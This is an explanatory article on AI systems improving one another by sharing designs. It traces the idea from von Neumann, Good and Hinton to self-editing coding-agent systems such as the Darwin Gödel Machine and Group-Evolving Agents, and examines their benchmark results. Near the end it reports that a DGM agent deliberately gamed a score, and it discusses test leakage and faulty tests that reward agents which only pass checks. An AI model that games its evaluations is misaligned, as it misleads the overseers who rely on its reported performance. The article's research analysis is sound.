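# How AI systems improve one another by sharing designs

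## What machines can share, and why it matters

Shared improvement happens when one machine adopts or builds on a change that another machine found. It is possible because much of what determines a machine's behaviour exists as a description that other machines can copy. For instance, an AI program that writes software may find a faster way to locate errors, and a second program can then use that method without repeating the search that found it.

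A design is any description that can be copied: code, written procedures, the numbers inside a trained model, or plans for hardware. People have long shared designs with one another, and in AI research machines have begun to do some of the finding, checking and copying themselves. This raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a group of machines that share designs improves faster than the same machines working separately. The second is whether sharing also makes the growth rate itself keep rising, which does not follow from a yes to the first.

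### Five kinds of design

Most current AI agents have two layers. One is a base model, a language model whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other is a scaffold around the model, made up of the code, tools and prompts that let it read files, run programs and work through a task in many steps. Agents can copy either layer and several other things.

| Design | What a copy costs | What the receiver needs |
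|---|---|---|
| Scaffold code | Almost nothing; the files are text | A base model that copes with the prompts and tools in the code |
| Skill file (a written procedure that an agent reads when it does a task) | Almost nothing; usually a few pages | The tools that the procedure calls for, and a model able to follow it |
| Research finding | Almost nothing to send | The ability, and the computation, to turn the finding into a working change |
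| Model weights | Storage and network capacity: a trillion weights at 16 bits each fill two terabytes | Software for that exact model, and enough memory to run it |
| Hardware plans | Almost nothing to send | A factory, materials, energy and time |

Something that is easy to copy can still take a lot of work to use. A chip layout can be sent as a file, but the receiver then has to manufacture the chip. Scaffold code runs immediately, though a prompt that suits one base model may do little for another. With a finding such as "this kind of training data helps with arithmetic", the receiver still has to work out what to change.

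The table also leaves out the computation used to search for designs. An agent may try a hundred changes before one works, and a comparison of sharing with solitary work has to count the ninety-nine failures. A matched comparison gives agents that share and agents that work alone the same total computation, including the search behind every copied design.

### Von Neumann's machine and its description

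Copying a finished machine by inspecting it is hard. The mathematician John von Neumann explained why in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), edited by Arthur Burks. A machine's parts connect in all directions, so it is hard for a copier to keep track of which ones it has already listed. A description can be written in a single line, which is easy to copy. Any device that copies an object must first extract a description and then build from it, so it is simpler to start from the description.

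Von Neumann was trying to solve a puzzle about complexity. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, because a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of it plus rules for building it. If that were always true, each generation of machines would be simpler than the last, yet living things have become more complex over generations.

His answer was a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, about a dozen kinds in all: girders, switches, muscle-like elements that contract, devices that weld and cut. The machine has three units. The constructor, A, takes in the description of any machine X, written φ(X), and builds X, using up the description as it goes. The copier, B, turns one description into two. The controller, C, runs the other two in order:

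1. B makes two copies of φ(X).
2. A builds X and uses up one copy in doing so.
3. C ties the remaining copy to X and cuts the pair loose.

If X is A + B + C, the machine produces a new A + B + C with φ(A + B + C) attached, which is a complete copy of itself that can repeat the process. This is not circular, because von Neumann defined all three units for an arbitrary X before substituting the machine's own description.

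In this scheme, A follows the description and B only copies it. Pesavento (1995), in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, simulated a working machine on a grid of cells that uses the description on its tape in both ways. A description can be much larger than the machine it describes. In this simulation, the tape took up 145,315 cells and the machine's body 6,329.

The separation matters for improvement because it lets machines inherit changes. Von Neumann added a fourth unit, D, which can be any other device, and asked what a random change would do. A change to the working parts of A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing properly. A change to the description of A, B or C leaves the next generation sterile. But a change to the description of D gives offspring with a modified D, and they pass the modification on. Von Neumann described inheritance only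 from parent to offspring, but A builds from any description in its code, whichever machine wrote it, so the same logic covers a machine that takes its description from a neighbour.

Von Neumann also conjectured that machines below a critical size, perhaps millions of parts, can only make simpler machines. Above that size, he thought, synthesis "can become explosive", with each machine producing others more capable than itself. He said that this idea would stay vague until somebody defined "complication" properly. His construction shows that machines can reproduce with heritable changes, but not how often useful changes would occur, and it assumes that the parts are already available.

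### Good's machines that design machines

Random changes are a slow way to improve a design. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) proposed that once a machine is good enough, it should be put to work designing a better one. Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) sketched a procedure in which people would educate a machine, teach it how it was built, and then ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor.

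The version that people usually cite is from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

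The first half of this follows from the definition. The second half does not. Suppose that each generation improves on the last by half as much as the one before: 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on without end. Every machine designs a better machine, exactly as Good required, and the whole line never gets more than about 21% above its starting point. Whether returns shrink like this is an empirical matter, and Good's argument contains no evidence on it. (His guess in 1962 for when it would all come to pass was 1978.)

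Good's 1962 essay is less famous but more relevant to sharing. He expected machines to communicate so closely that they could act as a single machine, an advantage over human committees, whose members must rely on speech. He thought that with close enough communication, whether there was one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

### Hinton's copies that pool their learning

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, explains how machines can share knowledge in the abstract for a May 2023 lecture (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023). Digital computers can run exact copies of one model on many machines, and the copies can pool what they learn. By contrast, an analog machine could learn by exploiting the quirks of its own circuits and use very little power, but its knowledge would be lost when the hardware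 failed. A newer machine could acquire that knowledge only by mimicking the older one's outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

The pooling works like this. Every copy starts with the same weights, w. Each one sees different data and works out the change to the weights that would fit its own data best, so that copy 1 arrives at Δ₁, copy 2 at Δ₂, and so on up to Δₙ. The copies exchange these changes and all move to

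w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n.

Every copy now carries something learned from data it never saw. In an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, which CEOInterviews transcribes in *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimated the traffic at about a trillion bits for a model with a trillion connections. That is 125 gigabytes, which takes 100 seconds to send at ten gigabits per second.

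Averaging requires models whose weights correspond one to one. In two models that learned separately, weights at the same position generally have unrelated functions, so averaging them is likely to produce a useless model. Models that differ can still learn from one another by distillation, in which a student model trains to reproduce a teacher's behaviour. The training algorithm in *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) requires only that the student be differentiable (roughly, that small changes to its weights change its output smoothly). Distillation is the mimicry that Hinton described for analog machines, and it requires a new round of training for every student.

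OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") argues that Hinton's picture misleads people about the systems in use. Large language models do nearly all their learning before release. Afterwards their weights stay fixed, and what looks like learning in a conversation is the model consulting stored text. The critique adds that two copies may call for opposite changes to the same weight. This objection seems weaker, at least for training, where developers routinely average partly conflicting changes and get a usable compromise. The fact that weights stay fixed after release seriously limits Hinton's argument. If an agent's weights do not change while it works, it has to share what it discovers in another form, such as code, a skill file or a written finding.

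### The cycle of shared improvement

Whatever the design, sharing goes through four steps.

1. **Propose.** A machine makes a candidate change to a design, either its own or one that it copied.
2. **Test.** It measures whether the change helps, usually on a set of tasks with known answers.
3. **Publish.** It puts the changed design, and preferably the test results, where other machines can read them.
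4. **Adopt.** Another machine copies the design, fits it to its own tools and base model, and may propose its next change from there.

Proposing and testing take most of the resources in software, but in hardware adoption can take the most because it means building something. Hinton's averaging combines the last two steps into one operation and doesn't test each copy's contribution separately, which is part of why it is fast.

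In parallel search, ten machines work on a problem separately and somebody keeps the best answer. Shared improvement adds the fourth step, in which a machine begins its next attempt from another machine's result. Improvement is recursive when a change makes the system better at producing further improvements. A skill file on reading tax forms can spread through a thousand agents without making any of them better at writing skill files, so shared improvement isn't always recursive. A single machine that improves its own method of search is improving recursively without sharing anything.

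The distinction matters when reading claims about self-improving AI. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated optimisation does not by itself amount to recursive improvement. They find that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. In their view, the evidence does not yet show that improvement reliably accelerates.

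### Ten machines, ten rounds

Take ten machines, each of which finds one 1% improvement in every round, for ten rounds. All hundred finds are different.

If the machines work alone, each one makes ten improvements and ends at 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.10 times its starting level. Picking the best machine at the end, as in parallel search, does not help, because they are all at 1.10. If the machines share every find and the gains multiply, each one ends with all hundred improvements, at 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.70 times its starting level. The group makes the same hundred discoveries in both cases. However, if every machine re-tests the nine finds it takes from the others in each round, sharing adds 900 tests to the original hundred.

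Sharing produces a large gain, but the growth rate does not rise over time. A machine working alone grows by 1% every round, while a sharing machine grows by 1.01¹⁰ − 1, or about 10.5%. The absolute gains get bigger only because they compound. The sharing group reaches after one round the level that a lone machine reaches after ten, and it remains ten times as fast. With outside inputs held fixed, the rate would rise only if better machines found improvements faster, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding them.

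The example optimistically assumes that another 1% gain can always be found. In *Fund UberTool?* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson imagined a company that develops a set of tools for improving one another. He argued that such "storms of mutual improvement" usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history were big and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

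The result in the example depends heavily on three further assumptions. The first is that the machines make different discoveries. If only five of the ten are distinct in each round, the machines end at 1.01⁵⁰, about 1.64, and if all ten machines make the same discovery every time, sharing adds nothing. The second is that the discoveries are compatible. If one machine speeds up a piece of code that another has deleted, the group can have only one of the two gains. The third is that the gains multiply. Even compatible gains may add instead, in which case a hundred of them give 2.00 rather than 2.70.

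Someone also has to verify that a shared change is a real improvement, which is hard when the gain is only 1%. Suppose an agent solves half of its test tasks and a change raises that to 50.5%. If the tasks are independent, each version must be tested on about 80,000 of them for the difference to be twice its standard error. A group that tests less than this will adopt some harmful changes. If 60 of the hundred shared changes each add 1% and the other 40 each take away 1%, every machine ends at about 1.22 times its starting level, not far above the 1.10 it would have reached alone with ten sound changes.

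## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an archive of designs

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected performance. Nobody knows how to produce such proofs for an agent built on a language model. For example, whether a tool for searching code helps the agent depends on the base model's training and on the task.

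In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. Their agent edits its own code, and the edited version then attempts a set of programming tasks. The system (DGM) keeps earlier versions in an archive so that later agents can branch off from any of them. It changes only the scaffold, not the base model. The main experiment used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the base model. The starting scaffold was deliberately simple, with one tool for running shell commands and another that could view or overwrite whole files but not edit individual lines.

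### One iteration

DGM produces each new agent in five steps.

1. A selection program picks a parent from the archive at random, with odds that favour high scores and few children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It then proposes one general improvement, written like a feature request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
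4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents on the main benchmark go on to another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Otherwise the program discards it.

o1, not the parent, diagnoses the parent's failures, following a prompt that the researchers wrote. The main skill that can improve from one generation to the next is therefore carrying out a request. o1 is also shown the benchmark's hidden tests, which could let answers leak into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

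The archive makes DGM a simple case of shared improvement, because each child starts with everything its lineage has accumulated. But each child has only one parent, so if an agent on one branch builds a good editing tool, agents on other branches have to reinvent it. Later systems relax this restriction by letting lineages exchange what they find.

### Why weaker designs stay

Suppose agent i solves a fraction αᵢ of its tasks and has nᵢ children that can still edit code. The selection program gives it the weight

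wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

and picks it with probability wᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. The score factor is 0.05 for an agent that solves 20% of its tasks, 0.27 at 40% and 0.50 at 50%. The other factor halves the weight after one working child and cuts it to a tenth after nine. So an agent that solves half its tasks and has nine working children has a weight of 0.050, while an agent that solves a fifth of them and has no children has 0.047. The program is about equally likely to pick either. No agent's chance falls to zero, except that an agent with a perfect score drops out.

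The system keeps weak agents because they can have high-scoring descendants. The best agent in the main experiment had two ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have ended the line at iteration 4. A feature can also work badly in one implementation and well in another, so a failed first attempt doesn't show that the idea was wrong. Sakana AI, which developed the system with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, reports in its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that some low-scoring ancestors had features that led to large gains in their descendants.

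### What eighty iterations found

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves one when its changes pass hidden tests. Polyglot has 225 smaller exercises in six programming languages. For Polyglot, OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the tasks while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did the self-editing.

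Over 80 iterations, DGM's score on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. OpenHands, a human-designed system, scored 51.0% on the same tasks. It was the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. On the full Polyglot benchmark, DGM's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. *Darwin Gödel Machine* appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, but its results date from spring 2025, and newer systems score far higher.

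The gains came from practical changes the agents made to their own code. They added an editor that could show selected lines and replace a particular string, and they started rejecting patches that changed only test files. They also started making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best one.

Part of the measured gain was probably luck. The score rose 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark. Picking the best of many candidates on a small set of tasks usually inflates the score in this way. The SWE-bench figure may be inflated too, since it also comes from a subset, whose 200 tasks all come from three projects (Django, Sphinx and Astropy).

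### Removing the archive and the self-editing

To find out which parts mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks | Children able to edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
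| No archive: always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it is a weak comparison because after one bad edit, it has to build everything that follows on that edit. The version that always edits the best agent is a better test of whether branching from weaker designs helps. The full method beat that version by about ten points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot. Chance seems unlikely to explain all of this difference, since three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

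However, the versions being compared did not cost the same. The full system cost $22,000, while the version with no archive and the version in which the original agent makes every edit cost roughly $10,000 each. Part of the difference arises because promising agents get more test tasks and better agents tend to use more computation on each. With the original agent as the only editor, the gains tapered off early, so another $12,000 might not have closed the gap, but nobody ran that experiment. Nobody spent $22,000 on a group of agents working separately, either. The closest comparison in the table is a single line of agents with less than half that budget.

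### Copying the result to other base models

Zhang and colleagues also attached the finished scaffold to other base models, without repeating the search. On SWE-bench, the scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 40.5 points, compared with 30 for the model used in the search.

Transfer on Polyglot was much weaker. The scaffold that had evolved with o3-mini raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%, about three more tasks out of 225 in each case. Gains this small are weak evidence that the improvements generalise, although Zhang and colleagues count them as further support. Perhaps the search had mostly corrected weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models did not share.

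The scaffolds also transferred between benchmarks with mixed success. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the one evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot scaffold scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, where the starting agent scored 20.0%.

The Polyglot figures show how much the fixed base model limits DGM. When Zhang and colleagues replaced o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original scaffold, the score rose from 14.2% to 32.0%, a slightly larger gain than 80 iterations of search had produced. DGM cannot retrain its base model, and the researchers left that for future work because of the computation it would need.

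### Does a better coder make better coders?

DGM is based on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming tasks will also be better at rewriting agents. There is good reason to think so, because rewriting an agent is a programming task. The table also has some evidence for it: when the original agent made every edit, fewer of the children worked and the best one was worse. But agents could improve as editors on average even if their individual scores remain a poor guide to which will have the best descendants.

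Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that the performance-based measures that guided DGM and a similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), correlated only weakly (between 0.27 and 0.44) with an agent's clade metaproductivity. A clade, a term borrowed from biology, is an agent together with all its descendants, and clade metaproductivity is the expected score of the best agent in the clade when the search ends.

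The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) therefore judges an agent by its family. It estimates metaproductivity by pooling every test result in the clade:

estimate = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade.

Suppose agent A solves 10 of 20 tasks and its two children solve 4 and 5 of 20. Agent B solves 6 of 20, but its two children solve 11 and 13. DGM's rule would favour A as the next parent because A has the higher score and both agents have the same number of children. HGM pools each agent's results with its children's, which gives 19 of 60 for A and 30 of 60 for B, so it favours B. This pooled estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with metaproductivity on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot.

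HGM chooses an agent by drawing a random number for each one from a distribution centred near its estimate, then picking the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider for agents that have had fewer tests, so they still get chances. The draws become less random as the budget runs out. HGM also separates testing from reproduction. DGM puts a new agent through a whole batch of tasks even if it fails the first nine, whereas HGM assigns one task at a time and can switch to a more promising agent between tasks.

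The estimate has two weaknesses. A new agent has no descendants, so its clade contains only itself and HGM's estimate depends entirely on that agent's score. The average also includes a family's failures, though the goal is to find its single best member. HGM partly corrects for this by testing high scorers more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a program could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine if it knew the true metaproductivity of every agent. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use no resources and every modification uses the same amount. The theorem gives a reason to estimate metaproductivity, but it doesn't guarantee how well HGM will perform, because HGM has only an estimate.

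HGM's best agent solved 34 of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (56.7%), against 32 (53.3%) and 30 (50.0%) for the best agents from the two older methods. This lead in accuracy is small, but DGM used 2.38 times as much processor time as HGM. An agent that evolved with GPT-5 mini and was then run with the larger GPT-5 also matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark.

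### Rewriting the improvement procedure

HGM chooses better parents, but it does not let agents rewrite the whole procedure for improving them. In DGM, agents cannot edit the prompt that tells o1 how to diagnose a failure, and that prompt is written specifically for coding agents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole improvement procedure inside the code that agents can edit. A hyperagent is one program that contains a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which modifies the program. The meta agent can read the archive and past results, and it can change any part of the program, including itself.

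This made little difference on coding. Over five runs of 80 iterations, the median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, which is comparable to DGM's gain. The difference appeared on other tasks, including predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions (the scoring rules that a robot learns from in simulation).

| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
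|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by people for each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The hyperagents' lead over the version of DGM that people had adapted is not statistically significant, but the table does show that the hyperagents made for themselves the adaptations that people had to make for DGM. The zeros for paper decisions exaggerate the progress. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in a format that the test could not read, while tossing a coin would get half of the decisions right.

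Zhang and colleagues introduced improvement@k to measure skill at improvement separately from skill at the task. They freeze a meta agent, let it produce up to k new task agents, and record how far the best one's test score exceeds the starting agent's. They set k to 50 and tested hyperagents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing robot rewards on an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

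The original meta agent achieved a gain of 0.0, while the transferred hyperagents achieved 0.630. Transferring the meta agent alone gave 0.620, and transferring the task agent alone gave 0.100, though with five runs that last figure is very uncertain (its interval reaches 0.560). This is the best evidence so far that an improvement procedure can itself improve, and that other agents can copy it as a separate design. The transferred procedures included a log of how scores changed between generations and a memory for conclusions. According to one stored note, generation 55 judged papers too harshly, generation 64 was better balanced, and the strengths of the two should be combined.

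The copied procedure seems to have made improvement come sooner without raising the final scores much. When the researchers unfroze the meta agents and ran both groups for 200 iterations on mathematics grading, the hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that is not statistically significant. A human-designed grader scored 0.670 on the same test, so there may have been little room for further improvement. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The base model, the tasks and the evaluation stayed fixed throughout, and the rule for choosing parents also stayed fixed in the main experiments.

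### Later scores and a flawed benchmark

Newer base models start above the level where DGM finished. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) began with a scaffold in which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-weight model, solved 68.3% of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They gave HGM and their own method the same budget of 200 task evaluations and 24 new agents. The Mendel machine can also show an agent how another lineage handled the same task. HGM reached 73.3% and the Mendel machine reached 78.3%, a difference of three tasks. The gap was much larger on a subset of Polyglot, where HGM rose from 50.8% to 77.9% and the Mendel machine to 93.2%.

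Liu and colleagues then took the scaffolds that had evolved on Polyglot and tested them on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The Mendel machine's scaffold raised the score from 16.7% to 26.7%, but HGM's lowered it to 13.3%. Copying a design that worked well on one set of tasks can therefore make a machine perform worse on another.

Comparisons across papers are even less reliable. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists SICA's reported rise from 17% to 53% alongside the results of DGM, HGM and the Mendel machine, but these systems used different base models and sometimes different tasks. Researchers are also changing how agents get feedback. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent gives feedback on each Polyglot task before the full evaluation and evolves together with the coding agent.

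SWE-bench Verified has turned out to be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues suspected in 2025 that models had seen it in training, and in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit confirming that leading models had seen some of the problems. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the full set of 500. The Decoder covered the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

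These faults probably do not account for most of DGM's gain. The base model was the same at the start and the end, so it had memorised the same things. But a scaffold that makes several attempts gives the model more chances to recall a known fix, and that gain would not carry over to new software. Faulty tests can also make the search favour an agent that happens to pass them over one that solves the problem properly. Sakana AI has reported a DGM agent that deliberately gamed a score.

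Zhang and colleagues chose Polyglot partly because models were less likely to have trained on it, but the benchmark now leaves little room to measure further improvement. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the base model, the scaffold that Liu and colleagues evolved on Polyglot solves 96.9% of the full benchmark, so a better design could solve at most seven more of the 225 tasks.

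## Group-Evolving Agents: sharing between lineages

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) presents GEA, a system that, unlike DGM, lets separate lineages learn from each other. GEA picks two parents at a time from the archive and pools their records. Each parent then revises its own code using all the pooled records. Like DGM, GEA edits only the scaffold.

### Choosing two parents

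GEA ranks every agent in the archive by

score = α × √novelty,

where α is the fraction of tasks that the agent solves. Novelty measures how unusual its set of solved tasks is. If two agents solve a and b tasks and have c of them in common, the distance between them is 1 − c/√(ab). An agent's novelty is its average distance from the four agents most similar to it.

Suppose there are 50 tasks. Agent A solves 25 of them. Its four nearest neighbours also solve 25 each, including 24 that A solves, so A's novelty is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04 and its score is 0.50 × √0.04 = 0.10. Agent B solves 20 tasks. Its nearest neighbours also solve 20 each, including 15 that B solves, so B's novelty is 1 − 15/20 = 0.25. Its score is 0.40 × √0.25 = 0.20, so GEA ranks B above A.

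Weng and colleagues describe novelty as a mild bias that does not dominate performance. The square root weakens the bias, since B has about six times A's novelty but gets only 2.5 times the credit. But with the same novelty, B would stay ahead of A as long as it solved at least ten tasks, so the bias isn't always mild.

The two agents with the highest scores become the parents, whereas DGM chooses parents by a random draw. A parent may not stay in the top two for long, because a child that solves nearly the same tasks becomes one of its nearest neighbours and lowers its novelty.

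### What goes into the pool

Each parent contributes four records: the past changes to its code, its attempt at one randomly chosen task that it has not solved, the log of that attempt, and the test outcome. OpenAI's o1 reads both parents' records and writes instructions for each parent. Each parent follows its instructions to modify its own code, so an iteration produces two children. The rule for joining the archive is much the same as DGM's.

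If one parent in GEA has a tool that the other lacks, o1 may find it in the records and prompt the second parent to build something similar. GEA does not copy files between agents. Building a tool takes more work than copying a file, but the second parent can fit the tool to its own code.

### The same number of agents, with and without sharing

Weng and colleagues compared GEA with a version of DGM in which lineages stayed isolated. On SWE-bench Verified, GEA ran for 30 iterations with two children per iteration, and the baseline ran for 60 iterations with one. On Polyglot, GEA ran for 20 iterations and the baseline for 40. Both systems started with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as the base model and switched to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 after producing the same number of agents.

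| | Isolated lineages | GEA |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best agent | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fifth-best agent | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Polyglot, best agent | 68.3% | 88.3% |
| Useful tools in the best SWE-bench agent, out of nine | 5 | 8 |
| Earlier agents that the best SWE-bench agent drew on | 9 | 17 |

The starting agent solved 20.0% of SWE-bench tasks, but some of the later improvement probably came from switching to Sonnet. Both systems made that switch, so the difference between their scores is better evidence about the effect of sharing than either system's improvement.

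GEA seems to have done better because it brought useful tools from different agents together in one agent. Weng and colleagues identified nine changes to the agents' tools that drove the improvement. The isolated lineages explored all nine between them, but their best agent had only five, because the other four arose on branches that it did not descend from. One of those four appeared as early as iteration 9. GEA's best agent had eight of the nine, and five of those came from different parents.

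The ancestor counts are weaker evidence. An agent with two parents in each generation accumulates ancestors about twice as fast as an agent with one, and 17 is about twice 9. GEA could have reached 17 even if the second parent usually contributed nothing useful.

The two systems also differ in how they choose parents, because Weng and colleagues built the baseline to follow DGM. They report no experiment that separates the effect of this difference from the effect of pooling records.

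### Repairing a broken agent

Weng and colleagues also tested whether sharing helps agents recover from faults. They put a bug into the scaffold of a randomly chosen GEA agent, paired it with a working agent from its original parent group, and counted the iterations the broken agent took to repair itself. Over five trials, paired agents needed an average of 1.4 iterations, compared with 5.0 for broken agents that had to repair themselves alone.

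The broken agent in each pair had a close relative whose records showed working code, so the test shows that a working example speeds up repair, which is useful but unsurprising. It doesn't show what happens when both agents have inherited the same bug. The solitary agents also had no archive, whereas in an ordinary DGM run the system could abandon the broken agent and branch from a working ancestor. If both members of a pair produced a child in every iteration, as they do in normal operation, 1.4 iterations would mean 2.8 new agents, so the reduction in computation is smaller than the iteration count suggests.

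The transfer test had a similar gap, because it showed that GEA's improvements are portable but not that sharing made them portable. Weng and colleagues ran GEA's best scaffolds with several other GPT and Claude models, and each model did better with the evolved scaffold than with the starting one on both benchmarks. They attribute this to the changes GEA found, which mostly concerned tools and workflow. For example, the three best SWE-bench agents all had the same change to how they handle tests, which Weng and colleagues credit with 22 points. But they did not run the baseline's scaffold on the other models, and DGM's scaffolds had already transferred to some new models without sharing between lineages.

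### Runs, tasks and costs

Weng and colleagues do not state how many times they ran each method. *MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes GEA's Polyglot score as the result of one run on 60 tasks. Scores of 88.3% and 68.3% correspond to solving 53 and 41 of 60 tasks.

The two SWE-bench scores may come from different sets of tasks, since only the best agents were tested on the full 500-task benchmark. The baseline's 56.7% matches 34 tasks solved out of 60, but no whole number out of 500. GEA's 71.0% matches 355 out of 500, but no whole number out of 60.

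Costs are also uncertain. Weng and colleagues estimate about $13,000 per method for SWE-bench and $1,500 for Polyglot, and call the two methods' costs "very similar", but they give no token counts. Multiplying their prices for testing one agent on 60 tasks by the number of agents gives $12,200 and $1,600, so the estimate appears to assume that an agent costs the same to test under either method. But the costs may differ, because agents with more tools may work longer on each task, and o1 has to read twice as many records in GEA. The experiment matched only the number of agents produced, so the two methods may have used different amounts of computation.

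Comparing GEA with human-built agents reveals little about the effect of sharing. On Polyglot, Weng and colleagues compare GEA's 88.3% with 52.0% for the open-source coding agent Aider running GPT-5. Both scores count only tasks solved on the first attempt. However, the base models differ, and the isolated lineages also beat Aider, by 16 points. On SWE-bench, GEA roughly matched the 71.8% that OpenHands scored with GPT-5.

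In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced part of the result by running GEA for ten generations with DeepSeek models. On the 60 tasks that guided each search, the best agents averaged 70.0% over two SWE-bench runs (standard deviation 2.4 points) and 85.6% over three Polyglot runs (standard deviation 4.2 points). If the original runs varied by similar amounts, luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 14 or 20 points. But Yan and colleagues quoted the published scores for isolated lineages instead of running their own, so nobody has independently repeated the main comparison.

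### Learning from the whole population

GEA shares records between two parents, but not what the other agents in the archive have learned. Yan and colleagues measured how much knowledge this might leave unused. In their Polyglot runs, at least one GEA agent solved each of the 60 tasks, but the best single agent solved 85.6% of them on average, a gap of 14.4 points. On SWE-bench the gap was 14.2 points.

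Some of this gap is chance. When Yan and colleagues tested one GEA agent five times on the same Polyglot tasks, it averaged 92.0% but solved every task at least once. Variation between runs can therefore put the combined score eight points above the average, even when there are no differences between agents to learn from.

Their own method, Population-Centered Evolution, compares the records of all the agents that have attempted a task. Of the 17 agents that had attempted one SWE-bench task, six had solved it, ten had submitted an empty patch, and one had changed only test files. Earlier agents had allowed more retries, which had not reliably helped. The comparison pointed to the code that ends an attempt, which did not check whether the agent had produced a patch. The next agent added that check and a limited number of repair attempts.

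With the same models, starting scaffold and rule for choosing parents, this method scored 72.1% to GEA's 68.9% on 200 SWE-bench tasks and 96.7% to GEA's 90.8% on the full Polyglot benchmark. It also used 36% fewer total tokens on SWE-bench and 59% fewer on Polyglot, mainly because its agents took shorter routes through their tasks.

On Polyglot, variants that compared attempts across the whole population finished between 98.3% and 100% on the 60 search tasks. Variants without that comparison finished between 90.0% and 93.3%, about the same as GEA's 90.0% in the main run. In one of these, the diagnosing model received a separate summary of every agent's attempt, so giving agents more records was not enough to produce the gain.

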